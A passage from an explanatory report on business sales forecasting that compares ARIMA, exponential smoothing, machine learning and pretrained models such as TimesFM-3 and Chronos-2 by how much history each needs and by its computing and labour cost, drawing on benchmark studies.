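Hyndman also objects to choosing a model from a leaderboard, because an average over many domains can hide poor results on a particular firm's series. ARIMA's opposite results on GIFT-Eval and the contest series support this objection. He recommends that firms test models on their own data, forecasting from several successive dates.

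His last criterion is total cost, including hosting, delays and dependence on a supplier. He describes statistical models as cheap and fast. This is true of Theta and exponential smoothing, but automatic ARIMA took longer than most of the pretrained models on fev-bench and longer than all of them in the September 2026 test. He is more convincing when he says that ARIMA's forecasts are easier to explain and that benchmarks rarely test how well a model forecasts when the market changes abruptly.

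A firm that follows his advice and also wants to avoid leakage should test Chronos-2 only on months after its release. By December 2026, it would have 13 such months, November 2025 to November 2026. That is plenty of comparisons for a firm with a thousand products, though all from the same year, but very few for a firm with one series. For the shop whose ARIMA forecasts miss by 14 units, an improvement as large as the one on fev-bench would reduce the monthly miss by about 4 units. If the monthly differences between the two models' misses again have a standard deviation of 8 units, the standard error over 13 months is 2.2 units. The improvement would then be less than two standard errors, too small for the shop to distinguish reliably from luck.

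## How much history does each kind of model need?

A firm with one series often can't tell from its own tests which model forecasts better, so it needs evidence from series about as long as its own, which is often short. Svetunkov and Boylan (2019) report in *State space ARIMA for supply chain forecasting* that companies very often have at most three years of data, because managers think older figures are no longer relevant.

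### The fewest months that will fit a model

Ordinary estimation needs more observations than there are parameters to estimate. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss the bare minimum for three common types of seasonal model. For monthly data with a trend, the count works out like this:

| Model | What uses up observations | Total | Minimum months |
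|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Constant, trend, 11 monthly effects | 13 | 14 |
| Airline model | 12 months lost to the seasonal difference, 1 to the ordinary difference, 2 error weights | 15 | 16 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3 smoothing weights, starting level, starting trend, 11 starting seasonal effects | 16 | 17 |

*Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, by De Alba and Mendoza, cites a minimum of 16 months of data for ARIMA, and *Know your time series*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, cites 17 for smoothing. With fewer observations, seasonal estimates have infinite margins of error, according to *Foresight* (2007), the journal that published De Alba and Mendoza's paper.

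The minimum is far too low for useful forecasts. With 16 months, differencing leaves the airline model only three values for estimating two weights. By the approximation used earlier, estimating the weights from so few values adds 67% to the expected squared error, though this figure is very rough. The increase falls to 18% with 24 months and 9% with 36.

Hyndman and Kostenko stress that how much additional data a firm needs depends on the noise in the series. Suppose a shop estimates its Christmas peak by averaging over several Decembers. If random variation has a standard deviation of 5 units, two Decembers give an estimate with a standard error of 5/√2, or about 3.5 units. If the standard deviation is 10 units, the shop needs eight Decembers for the same precision. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the history needed, assuming that the peak stays the same over those years.

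No fixed number works for every series. SAS's documentation for *The ARIMA Procedure* calls for at least 30 observations. Differencing 30 monthly observations for the airline model leaves 17 values, and 30 weekly observations don't cover even one yearly cycle. In *Fitting models to short time series*, published on Hyndsight, Hyndman sees no justification whatever for the "magic number of 30".

He also ran automatic ARIMA on the 144 series from the first M competition that had fewer than 20 observations, and it chose a model with at most one parameter for 127 of them. A later run, in *Forecasting very short time series*, also produced 127 such models. On short series, the penalty on extra parameters can therefore make the software leave out a real seasonal pattern.

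### Getting by with two years

Svetunkov and Boylan say that conventional seasonal ARIMA needs at least three years of data in practice, one to start the model and two to fit it. They propose a version that needs only two. It estimates the model's starting values by running the model forwards and backwards through the data three times, so it can use the first year for fitting too. They tested it on 4,267 monthly series from an American retailer, with 27 months for training and nine held out for testing, and report that it did well on accuracy and speed. They warn that estimates from two years of data can be unreliable.

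A much simpler method can be better with so little data. De Alba and Mendoza forecast a year's total by dividing the total so far by the share that usually comes in by that month. If 40% of annual sales came in by the end of May in earlier years, and this year's sales to May are 480, the forecast for the year is 480/0.4, or 1,200.

One study compared a Bayesian version of this method with ARIMA on household electricity use in Iowa City, updating the forecast of the 1978 total every month. With two earlier years of data, the average error was 1.0% for the Bayesian method and 8.0% for ARIMA. With seven earlier years, it was 1.2% for the Bayesian method and 0.5% for ARIMA. The five extra years greatly improved ARIMA but did not help the Bayesian method, which estimated very little from the data. This is only one series and one test year, but the reversal is large.

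### A learning curve for machine learning

The 2018 study in which statistical models beat machine learning on single series used short monthly records. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) argued in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* that the short records explained this result. They took 90 series with at least 1,000 observations each and cut them all to 1,000. The series included daily and monthly data from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics.

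They trained five statistical and five machine-learning models on the first 18 values of each series and forecast the 19th. They then added the 19th value to the training data, forecast the 20th, and continued to the end of the series. They ranked the models at each step and averaged the ranks over the 90 series to get a learning curve, which shows how a model's relative accuracy changes as the training data grows.

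Statistical models ranked better with histories of up to about 144 observations, which Cerqueira and colleagues took to be the longest in the 2018 study. Machine-learning models ranked better with longer histories. They could hardly have done well with the shortest histories, which had 18 observations, because each model used the ten previous values as inputs and so had only eight complete rows to learn from.

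The result is less encouraging for a firm that needs a forecast for the whole year. In the same test with forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning models became as accurate as the statistical models, but not more accurate. ARIMA had the best average rank of the ten methods, 4.77, followed by a rule-based machine-learning model at 4.95 and a penalised linear regression at 4.97. The study counted that regression as machine learning, so it didn't purely compare linear with nonlinear models. It also left out neural networks and boosted trees, which might have needed more or less data.

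For monthly sales, 144 observations are 12 years and 1,000 are 83 years. The study therefore supports the claim that history length matters, but it gives most firms little reason to fit a machine-learning model to one monthly series. (A firm with many series can pool them, which adds training examples without adding years.)

### A test where the right model is known

With real data, nobody knows which model generated the series, so Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from nine known processes. They made 200 series from each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for 7,200 in all. TimesFM-3 could not have seen any of them in training. They fixed the main design before producing any forecasts, and scored each method on the next 12 values.

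The table gives the average MASE of automatic ARIMA first and of TimesFM-3 second:

| Process | 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One past value | 1.49 / 1.42 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 1.32 / 1.31 | 1.27 / 1.25 |
| One past value and one past error | 1.71 / 1.68 | 1.58 / 1.52 | 1.52 / 1.46 | 1.37 / 1.38 |
| ARIMA with a trend | 5.28 / 4.66 | 4.68 / 4.27 | 3.94 / 4.02 | 4.20 / 4.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.28 / 1.32 | 1.01 / 1.30 | 0.89 / 1.12 | 0.89 / 1.16 |
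| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.57 / 1.15 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.69 |
| Sudden shift in level | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.08 / 1.14 | 1.08 / 0.75 | 1.33 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.69 |
| One past value, with volatile and calm spells | 1.37 / 1.32 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 1.10 / 1.10 | 1.19 / 1.20 |

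History length made the greatest difference on the seasonal ARIMA series. With two yearly cycles of history, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than ARIMA's, but with four or more, ARIMA's was 21% to 24% lower.

ARIMA did badly with 24 months of history because the software didn't select a seasonal model for any of the 200 series, although the researchers had set the period to 12. With 48 months, it selected a seasonal model for every series. Two years contain only one year-on-year change for each calendar month, and Svetunkov and Boylan warn that tests for seasonality are unreliable on such small samples. When Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the test with the R version of the software, it also selected no seasonal models at 24 months.

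Exponential smoothing had the same trouble because of the AICc penalty for extra parameters. A smoothing model with trend and seasonality has 17 parameters, including the error variance, while single smoothing has three. With 24 months of data, the penalties are 136 and 7, so the seasonal model has to fit far better to be chosen. With 48 months, they are 54 and 7. When the software was run on 200 series generated by a seasonal smoothing process, it chose a seasonal form for none of them at 24 months and for all of them at 48.

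### A correct model that nobody can estimate

A model is correct if its form matches the process that generated the data, and estimable if there is enough data to choose that form and find its weights with reasonable precision. For series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process, seasonal ARIMA was correct at every length, but automatic software could estimate it only on the longer series.

Ebrahim and colleagues separated choosing the orders from estimating the weights by testing a version of ARIMA that was given the correct orders. It beat TimesFM-3 on 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and series length. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, having to choose the orders raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10% to 14% at 24 observations. An analyst with good reasons to choose a particular form in advance could therefore avoid some of this added error. But knowing the orders helped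 little on the seasonal series with 24 months, where 156 of the 200 fits with known orders failed to converge.

Seasonal naive has no parameters to estimate. On the seasonal ARIMA series, its MASE at 24 months was 1.03, less than half of ARIMA's and also lower than TimesFM-3's. At 48 months it was still almost level with ARIMA (1.02 against 1.01), and ARIMA's lead reached 12% only at 96 months. But on the seasonal smoothing series, ARIMA's error was already 35% lower than seasonal naive's at 48 months. Four years of data can therefore be enough to fit a seasonal ARIMA model but too little for it to forecast much better than repeating last year's figures.

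### How far the simulation carries over

TimesFM-3's main strength in the simulation was that it never did very badly. For every process and series length, its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best of the six main methods. ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, on the two-year seasonal ARIMA series, and falls to 1.62 if the seasonal series with two cycles are left out. Chronos-2 is also pretrained but had a worst ratio of 2.75, so not all pretrained models share this strength.

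ARIMA's advantage on longer seasonal series remained when the researchers drew new parameters for every series. It shrank when each past month had a 3% chance of being a large outlier, with ARIMA leading at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%. Sales records often contain a few extreme months, so a lead of 21% to 24% is probably too optimistic for a real shop.

For intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's low MASE is misleading because a constant forecast of zero scored even lower. When the researchers scored predicted quantiles instead, the quantiles of past data were slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3's at every length. A firm forecasting spare parts could do as well by looking up how often each level of demand had occurred.

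A long history didn't make TimesFM-3 reliable for distant forecasts either. The researchers extended the horizon to 48 steps and gave the model 200 observations of a series that had levelled off near 200 units. It forecast a fall to 128 by the last step, and its MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the latest value. Firms that plan more than two years ahead should compare such forecasts with recent sales before using them.

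### Cutting real histories short

Ebrahim and colleagues also reran their test on 1,000 monthly M4 series after hiding all but the last 24, 48 or 96 months from the models. Every version forecast the same 18 months, and the scaling for MASE stayed the same, so only the available history changed:

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
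| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3's error was 11% below ARIMA's with two years of data, 6% below with four and 1% below with the full history, which was typically over 23 years. ARIMA gained more from extra data because it has to learn everything from that one series. ARIMA beat seasonal naive even with two years of data, unlike in the simulation, probably because many real series have weaker seasonal patterns and more trend.

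With four years of history, an average of three standard models was as accurate as the pretrained models. A firm with 48 months of data can therefore remove most of ARIMA's disadvantage without a pretrained model. At 24 months, the average was still 5% to 7% less accurate than TimesFM-3 and TiRex, though the difference wasn't tested for statistical significance. The pretrained models may also have been trained on some M4 data, and hiding the older months doesn't rule that out.

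ARIMA narrowly led the test on American economic series from January 2025 onwards. Every model had 20 years of monthly history, so the result applies only to long records. In the months from November 2025 alone, which follow the release of every model except TimesFM-3, ARIMA still had the lowest error, 0.722 against 0.857 for TimesFM-3. Much of TimesFM-3's deficit comes from a few series on which it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates.

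### Looking for a break-even point

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) looks for the smallest amount of training data a classical method needs to match the best zero-shot foundation model. It covers 30 datasets, with seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost trained on the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The foundation models were versions of Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, plus Lag-Llama, all older than Chronos-2.

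The foundation models were ahead at every training size on 16 of the 30 datasets. On six, a classical method caught up with at most 5% of the data, and on eight it needed between 20% and all of it. But ten of the 16 datasets contain hourly or more frequent data, and none is monthly. On all five monthly datasets, a classical method was ahead once it had the full training data:

| Monthly dataset | Training months | Break-even, in months | Best foundation model, MASE | Best classical method, MASE |
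|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 46 | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (ARIMA) |
| M3 | 49 | 24 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |
| Hospital patients | 50 | 25 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) |
| Tourism | 145 | 29 | 1.364 | 1.108 (seasonal naive) |
| American economy | 436 | 21 | 0.638 | 0.594 (ETS) |

There are two reasons not to take these break-even points of 21 to 46 months literally. The first is that the foundation models always received the whole earlier history when forecasting, up to their own limits, whatever the size of the training set. The classical models also received that history but could estimate their parameters only from the training set. The study therefore measures how much data a classical model needs for fitting when a long history is available for forecasting. A firm with only two years of records can't give either kind of model a longer history.

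Second, Jerome and Simon combined each collection into a single series. They took up to 50 series from most collections (100 for M4's monthly data), dropped the shortest quarter, put the rest on a common scale and averaged them. If 50 products each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 units, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The results therefore describe a series more like a category total than a single product, and a noisier product would need more months to reach the same precision.

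### The rule for series under 700 points

Jerome and Simon offer one rule that needs no testing: a firm with only part of a series' history should start with a zero-shot foundation model if the series has fewer than 700 training observations and at least slight seasonality. Ten of their datasets meet this condition, and on all ten, no classical method matched the foundation models when given less than 20% of the training data.

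On six of the ten datasets, however, the classical methods weren't fitted at those sizes. The researchers fitted them only when there were at least 15 observations, or one full seasonal cycle if that was longer, and less than 20% of these short series was too little. For the M3 series, for example, 20% of the training data is under ten months. The foundation models beat the classical methods at those sizes on only four datasets, which contain hourly, daily and weekly data. On the four monthly datasets affected by the rule, a classical method eventually won.

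The threshold of 700 isn't precise either. The longest dataset below it had 579 training observations and the shortest above it had 4,383, so any threshold between those two would have sorted the datasets the same way. For monthly data, 700 observations are 58 years, so nearly every monthly business series counts as short, whether it covers three years or 30.

For other cases, the researchers recommend a pilot test in which the classical methods train on 5% to 10% of the data. That works for a long hourly record, but 10% of a 48-month series is less than five months. They also tried to use a series' length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation to predict which kind of model would perform better. Their predictions were right for 40% of datasets, while always guessing that the foundation model would stay ahead was right for 53%.

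Short histories also made it risky to train the foundation models further. The researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small number of added weights. With the full training data, LoRA improved accuracy by more than 5% on three datasets and reduced it by more than 5% on 11. The error rose by 52% on the M4 weekly series. A firm with a few years of data for one product should use such a model without further training.

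### Years of monthly and weekly data

This is roughly what the evidence supports for a single seasonal series of monthly sales:

| Years | Months | Weeks | Reasonable choice for monthly forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 52 | Too short for any of the three seasonal models; borrow a seasonal pattern |
| 2 | 24 | 104 | Seasonal naive if the pattern is strong, or a pretrained model |
| 3 | 36 | 156 | Seasonal ARIMA becomes practical; compare it with seasonal naive |
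| 4 | 48 | 208 | An average of ARIMA and other standard models, or a pretrained model |
| 8 | 96 | 416 | ARIMA alone comes within about 5% of the best methods |
| 12 | 144 | 624 | Local machine learning may catch up, mainly one month ahead |

The row for three years is the least certain, because neither the simulation nor the M4 test included 36 months. A firm with only one year of data can often find a seasonal pattern elsewhere. *Know your time series* suggests starting from the estimates for an earlier version of the product or for its whole category.

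Weekly records supply more observations per year, but still only one Christmas peak. Less than three years of weekly data gives a local machine-learning model 144 observations, but the advantage Cerqueira and colleagues found at that size was only for forecasting the next observation. A shop that wants a weekly forecast for the coming year needs to forecast all 52 weeks.

By a simple count, the airline model needs at least 56 weeks of data when the period is 52. But with only two years of data, seasonal differencing bases each week's pattern mostly on one noisy week a year earlier. OTexts points out that this method doesn't require the seasonal pattern to be smooth, whereas Fourier terms let neighbouring weeks inform one another. With three sine-cosine pairs, two years of data give about 17 observations per coefficient. The shortest wave lasts 17 weeks, so the model also needs a separate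 variable for a narrow peak such as Christmas.

The break-even study is a poor guide to weekly data. Foundation models stayed ahead on all three of its weekly datasets, but Jerome and Simon capped the seasonal period for ARIMA and ETS at 24, so neither could represent a yearly pattern. On the retail dataset, with 54 weeks of training data, the foundation model led ARIMA by only 2%.

*Know your time series* advises firms against deleting old sales records, since methods such as exponential smoothing can adapt to change and old data help to estimate the effects of rare events such as Christmas. In the M4 test, extending the history from four years to eight lowered ARIMA's error by 4%, more than half the 7% reduction from replacing ARIMA with Chronos-2 at four years.

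## What does the extra accuracy cost in computing and labour?

A firm with four years of monthly sales can get about the same accuracy by averaging the forecasts of three standard models as by using a pretrained one, so its choice may depend on what each costs to run. Researchers usually report computing time because software can record it automatically. They seldom record how long people spent building a model, although that time can easily cost more than the computing.

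### Two hundred networks against two standard models

In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) returned to the 1,045 monthly M3 series on which ARIMA had beaten local neural networks in 2018. This time they trained global networks, using four designs from Amazon's free GluonTS toolkit: DeepAR, a plain feed-forward network, a transformer, and WaveNet, first used to generate sound. Amazon also supported the research.

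They trained 50 networks of each design from random starting weights and used the median of all 200 forecasts. Their main benchmark was the median of automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which is simply the average when there are only two forecasts. The table gives sMAPE in percent at several horizons, and the time each method needed for all 1,045 series:

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Average, 1 to 18 | Minutes |
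|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 8.02 | 9.94 | 11.63 | 16.46 | 11.98 | 44 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 8.24 | 9.80 | 10.92 | 15.63 | 11.17 | 34 |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 7.91 | 9.45 | 10.73 | 15.07 | 10.97 | 78 |
| 50 DeepAR networks | 8.05 | 9.78 | 10.91 | 15.16 | 11.25 | 9,064 |
| All 200 networks | 8.55 | 8.87 | 10.06 | 13.81 | 10.41 | 20,680 |

The 200 networks had an average sMAPE 5% lower than that of the two standard models, and a MASE 2% lower. For a shop that sells about 100 units of a product each month, the average miss would fall from roughly 11 units to 10.4. The networks took more than 14 days to train and forecast, 265 times as long as the standard models. Theta, one of the fastest methods in the 2018 study, had an sMAPE of 10.89% on the same series, so the networks' error was only about 4% lower.

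The 14 days exclude tuning, which means choosing the settings that training leaves fixed, such as the number of layers. DeepAR had at least 12 such settings. Three options for each would give 531,441 combinations, and testing any one of them means training a network and scoring it on held-out months. The researchers used a search program that concentrates on promising combinations, but tuning the four designs still took 7,289 hours, apparently of machine time, since the search ran automatically. A firm could search less thoroughly or keep the same settings for several years.

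### Why the networks did better at long horizons

In forecasts one month ahead, the 200 networks' error was 8% higher than the two standard models'. The networks were less accurate for the first three months but more accurate from the fourth, and their error over months 13 to 18 was 8.5% lower. The standard models would have been better for a shop that reorders stock every month, and the networks for one that sets an annual budget.

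Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to what each method minimises when it is fitted. ARIMA and smoothing software chooses the weights that give the smallest errors one month ahead, then forecasts later months from its own earlier forecasts, so errors accumulate. The networks, they argue, learn to forecast all 18 months, which makes them somewhat less accurate for the next month but more accurate for later ones.

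They tested this idea on a simple smoothing model with a trend. They fitted one version to minimise the error one month ahead and another to minimise the average error over 18 months. The second version did worse at short horizons and better at long ones. The idea doesn't explain everything, because DeepAR and WaveNet both build their forecasts one month at a time, yet DeepAR did well one month ahead and WaveNet did badly. Still, a firm that needs annual forecasts can try fitting a simple model to the longer horizon before it pays for neural networks.

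### How much of the computing was necessary?

On all 3,003 M3 series, the networks had an sMAPE of 12.27%, against 13.04% for the two standard models, a 6% reduction. The reduction was 5.5% on monthly series and over 7% on quarterly and yearly ones. The standard models performed relatively well on strong seasonal patterns, while the networks did so on noise and trends.

The gap is smaller against a better statistical method, which smooths the data, shrinks the seasonal factors and applies a variant of Theta. That method scored 12.71%, and the networks' lead over it was 3.5% overall and 2.7% on monthly series.

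The researchers also found that about 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy as 200, with roughly a third of the computing. On the full M3 data, DeepAR and the feed-forward network together scored 12.25%, slightly better than all four designs. These two had taken about half the total time on the 1,045 monthly series. But a firm wouldn't know in advance which pair to choose, and the worst pair scored 12.99%, almost the same as the two standard models.

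### A cheap server against a managed service

Nixtla, a company that publishes the free StatsForecast package, also has an enterprise product, which it promotes in Nixtla's *Automatic Model Selection with StatsForecast for Time Series Forecasting*. It therefore has a commercial interest in comparisons that favour its tools. In one such comparison, posted on Reddit by fedegarzar, a combination of statistical methods competed with Amazon Forecast, an automated cloud service, on retail data:

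| Method | Weighted error | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical combination | 0.669 | 14.5 minutes | $1.20 |
| Amazon Forecast | 1.617 | 4.1 hours | $803.53 |

The test used M5's error measure. If it also used M5's final 28 days, Amazon Forecast's error was almost twice the seasonal naive forecast's 0.847. Such a poor result suggests a problem with the set-up. The post concludes that classical methods beat machine learning on speed, accuracy and cost, but Nixtla lists ARIMA among the algorithms that Amazon Forecast draws on, so the test didn't compare classical methods with machine learning alone.

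The prices are more useful than the accuracy figures. The managed service costs about $800 more per run than the cheap server, but the server requires someone who knows some Python. A few hours of that person's time could cost as much as one run of the service, though the savings from using the server would grow with each later run.

### When someone else has paid for the training

A firm that uses a pretrained model doesn't have to repeat the 14 days of training or the months of tuning. It pays only for the forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations each, after a warm-up run:

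| Method | Milliseconds per series | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.8 | One processor core |
| Theta | 9.1 | One processor core |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 106.7 | One processor core |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2,369.7 | One processor core |
| TimesFM-3 | 47.1 | Processor, 12 threads |
| TimesFM-3 | 24.9 | Consumer graphics card |

At these speeds, ARIMA takes 39 minutes to forecast a thousand products on one core, while TimesFM-3 takes 47 seconds on an ordinary processor. TimesFM-3 used 12 threads at once, but even if each thread counts as a full core, it needed only about a quarter of ARIMA's processor time. Pretrained models also ran faster than automatic ARIMA in the fev-bench timings. A firm therefore can't justify choosing an ARIMA search over a pretrained model to save computing, although Theta needs less computing than either.

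TimesFM-3 also needs only modest hardware. It runs without a graphics card, takes 2 to 4 seconds to load and occupies about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, however many series the firm has. A larger workload could still justify a graphics card.

Licences can restrict the choice of model more than hardware does. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights and requires a separate licence for any "commercial or production activity". A shop that used the model's forecasts to order stock would need one. The source code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a developer who checks only the code's licence could miss the restriction.

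The weights of Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5 carry the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as TimesFM-3 on the M4 histories cut to four years, so a firm with that much data loses little accuracy by using Chronos-2 if the restriction on TimesFM-3 rules that model out.

A network that someone else trained on other data can also be less accurate when the firm's series are unusual. Makridakis and colleagues warn that it may miss patterns specific to the firm, and that it eventually goes out of date unless it is retrained. The firm then has to adopt a newer model or pay for training after all.

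### Searching fewer models

Automatic ARIMA is slow because it fits many candidate models to each series. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, tested whether the software needs to consider so many. They used 50,045 monthly series from M, M3 and M4 and limited the total number of autoregressive and error terms, monthly and seasonal together. The airline model has two such terms. Within each limit, the software tried every combination:

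| Most terms allowed | Combinations | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 4.281 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 16.065 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 255.347 |

The forecasts were most accurate with a limit of four terms. A limit of two made them less than 1% worse, took about one-thirtieth of the time and gave the best prediction intervals. A limit of eight took 60 times as long as a limit of four and made the forecasts slightly worse, which supports Hyndman's suspicion that ARIMA's large choice of models harms its accuracy. A full search with a limit of two or three is therefore a sensible default for a firm with thousands of monthly series.

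Petropoulos and colleagues made a similar cut to exponential smoothing. They kept eight of its 19 usable forms, dropping those whose trend never fades, those whose trend grows by a percentage each month, and those that combine multiplicative errors with additive seasonality. Forecast error (MASE) fell from 1.046 to 0.942, and computing time fell from 1.27 to 0.37 seconds. Most of the accuracy gain came from dropping percentage trends, which standard R software already leaves out by default. The eight forms took 54% less time than the 15 left after that step and were marginally more accurate.

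They also trained one LightGBM model on all the series. Its MASE was 0.921, about 1% below ARIMA with up to four terms and 2% below the reduced smoothing set. The model took 7.7 seconds per series, including tuning, 54 times as long as ARIMA with up to two terms. Unlike the other two methods, it produced no prediction intervals, so a firm that needs them to set safety stock would have to do further work to get them.

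### The computing bill in dollars

A second test used 28,298 series of daily sales from M5, each for one product in one Walmart store. Petropoulos and colleagues compared a reduced set of exponential smoothing models with boosted trees, a simplified version of the winning M5 entry. They forecast 13 successive 28-day periods, retraining the models each time. The errors were nearly equal, at 0.714 for the smoothing models and 0.717 for the trees, but the trees took 0.71 seconds per series and the smoothing models took 0.42.

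The researchers then estimated the computing cost for a retailer of Walmart's size. With 5,000 stores and 200,000 products in each, it would have a billion series to forecast. At an assumed price of five cents per hour for one processor core, each round of forecasts would cost about $9,850 with the trees and $5,800 with the smoothing set. Using the smoothing set would save $210,600 a year with weekly forecasts, or nearly $1.5 million with daily ones.

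These savings come from the large number of series. At the same rates, a shop with 1,000 products would pay about one cent per round to use the trees. Smoothing would save it less than half a cent, so the shop has no financial reason to prefer the faster method.

If the large set of networks in the deep-learning study had run for all 345 hours on a 16-core machine at the same price, each round of training and forecasting would have cost about $276, and the tuning about $5,800, for only 1,045 series. This is only a rough illustration, because graphics processors would change both the price and the time. The delay could matter more than the money, because 14 days of computing would use up half of every month before a monthly forecast was ready.

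### Retraining less often and combining fewer models

Training accounted for most of the time in the deep-learning study, so a firm can save a lot of computing time by training less often. Retraining a global model every four weeks instead of every week cuts the number of training runs from 52 to 13 a year. The model can still use the latest sales as inputs to each new forecast. With ARIMA, the firm can keep the chosen orders for several months and re-estimate only the coefficients, which means fitting one model per series instead of dozens of models.

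A model's parameters can go out of date between retrainings. If customers begin to respond differently to price cuts in April, a model last trained in January will still apply the old effect. The firm can test a retraining schedule on past data, using several forecast dates, before adopting it.

*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts, treats the retraining schedule and the choice of models as one decision. It reports that combinations of two or three models often come close to the best accuracy, and that combinations chosen for low cost remain competitive. Similarly, in the M3 results, two standard models came within 6% of 200 networks.

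### Sending only some series to the expensive model

A firm can also use two models and decide for each series which one to run. Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026) tested this in *The Complexity Router* on 4,227 daily M4 series and 862 hourly traffic series. Their model with the lower computing needs was DLinear, a small linear network that separates trend from the rest of the series. They paired it with a pretrained model that needs more computation, Chronos for the M4 data and TimesFM-2.5 for traffic. All three authors work at Google, which develops TimesFM.

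Before running either model, their program calculates four features of a series' history:

- spectral entropy, which is high when the variation is spread over cycles of many lengths;
- the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean;
- the correlation between each value and the one a season earlier;
- how closely the series follows a straight line.

The researchers used 40% of the series to find the threshold for each feature at which the pretrained model began to win more than 60% of the time. Under the simplest rule, a series that passed one threshold went to the pretrained model. For the M4 data, the threshold for the coefficient of variation was 0.407. A product that averages 100 sales with a standard deviation of 45 has a coefficient of 0.45, so it would go to the pretrained model.

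On the remaining M4 series, MASE was 1.233 with DLinear throughout and 1.206 with the pretrained model throughout. The rule used the pretrained model for only 32% of the series and scored 1.179. It beat the pretrained model in all 100 random splits of the series. Choosing the better model for every series with hindsight would have given 1.059, so the rule's four simple features captured only part of the possible gain. On the M4 and traffic series together, a logistic regression on the same features used the pretrained models for 52% of the series and lowered MASE from 1.086 to 1.060.

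Routing saves computing only if the expensive model costs enough more than the cheap one to cover the calculation of the features. With *C* for the cost of each model, α for the share of series sent to the expensive one, and ε for the cost of the features measured in cheap forecasts, the condition is

$$\frac{C_{\text{expensive}}}{C_{\text{cheap}}} > 1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}$$

Calculating the features used for routing took about as long as seven DLinear forecasts. When 31% of forecasts go to the pretrained model (α), routing breaks even if that model needs about 11 times as much computing per forecast as DLinear. If it needs 100 times as much, routing uses 39% of the computing that the pretrained model would use alone. If it needs only 10 times as much, routing uses 7% more than the pretrained model alone.

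Soni and colleagues found DLinear more than 2,000 times faster than TimesFM-2.5, but they ran the two models on different hardware and may have run the pretrained model on one series at a time. They also gave the pretrained models only the latest 30 days of M4 data, which may have reduced their accuracy. DLinear's score on the traffic data varied by about 0.05 between training runs. That is more than the 0.027 by which it trailed the pretrained model on M4, so retraining DLinear could change which model does better on a given series.

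The test didn't include ARIMA. Automatic ARIMA took 50 times as long as TimesFM-3 in the timings above, so sending easy series to it would raise computing costs. Theta would be a better choice for those series. Sending 31% of series to TimesFM-3 and the rest to Theta would save about 25 milliseconds per series, or 25 seconds for a thousand products. For most firms, better accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to try routing than lower computing costs.

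### What people's time adds

If an analyst costs a firm $60 an hour (an invented figure) and computing costs five cents per core-hour, an hour of the analyst's time costs as much as 1,200 core-hours. That is enough computing for about a million ARIMA searches with up to four terms, or monthly searches for a thousand products for 84 years. Such a firm would save far more by cutting an hour of the analyst's work than by making an ARIMA search faster.

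The M competition recorded how long its Box-Jenkins experts worked, but the newer studies of computing cost described here don't report staff hours, so they give no good current figure for the labour a forecasting model needs. Makridakis and colleagues describe building an accurate deep-learning model as closer to an art, dependent on the forecaster's skill and experience. General-purpose toolkits need the most expertise, while automated ones are easier to use but harder to adapt to a particular forecasting task.

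Pretrained models remove most of the design and tuning, but a firm still has to connect the model to its sales records, correct bad data, enter planned promotions and deliver the forecasts to the people who order stock. ARIMA needs the same work, so a firm choosing its first system can largely leave this work out of the comparison. A firm with a working ARIMA system would have to pay for much of it again if it switched, and should probably run both systems side by side for a while.

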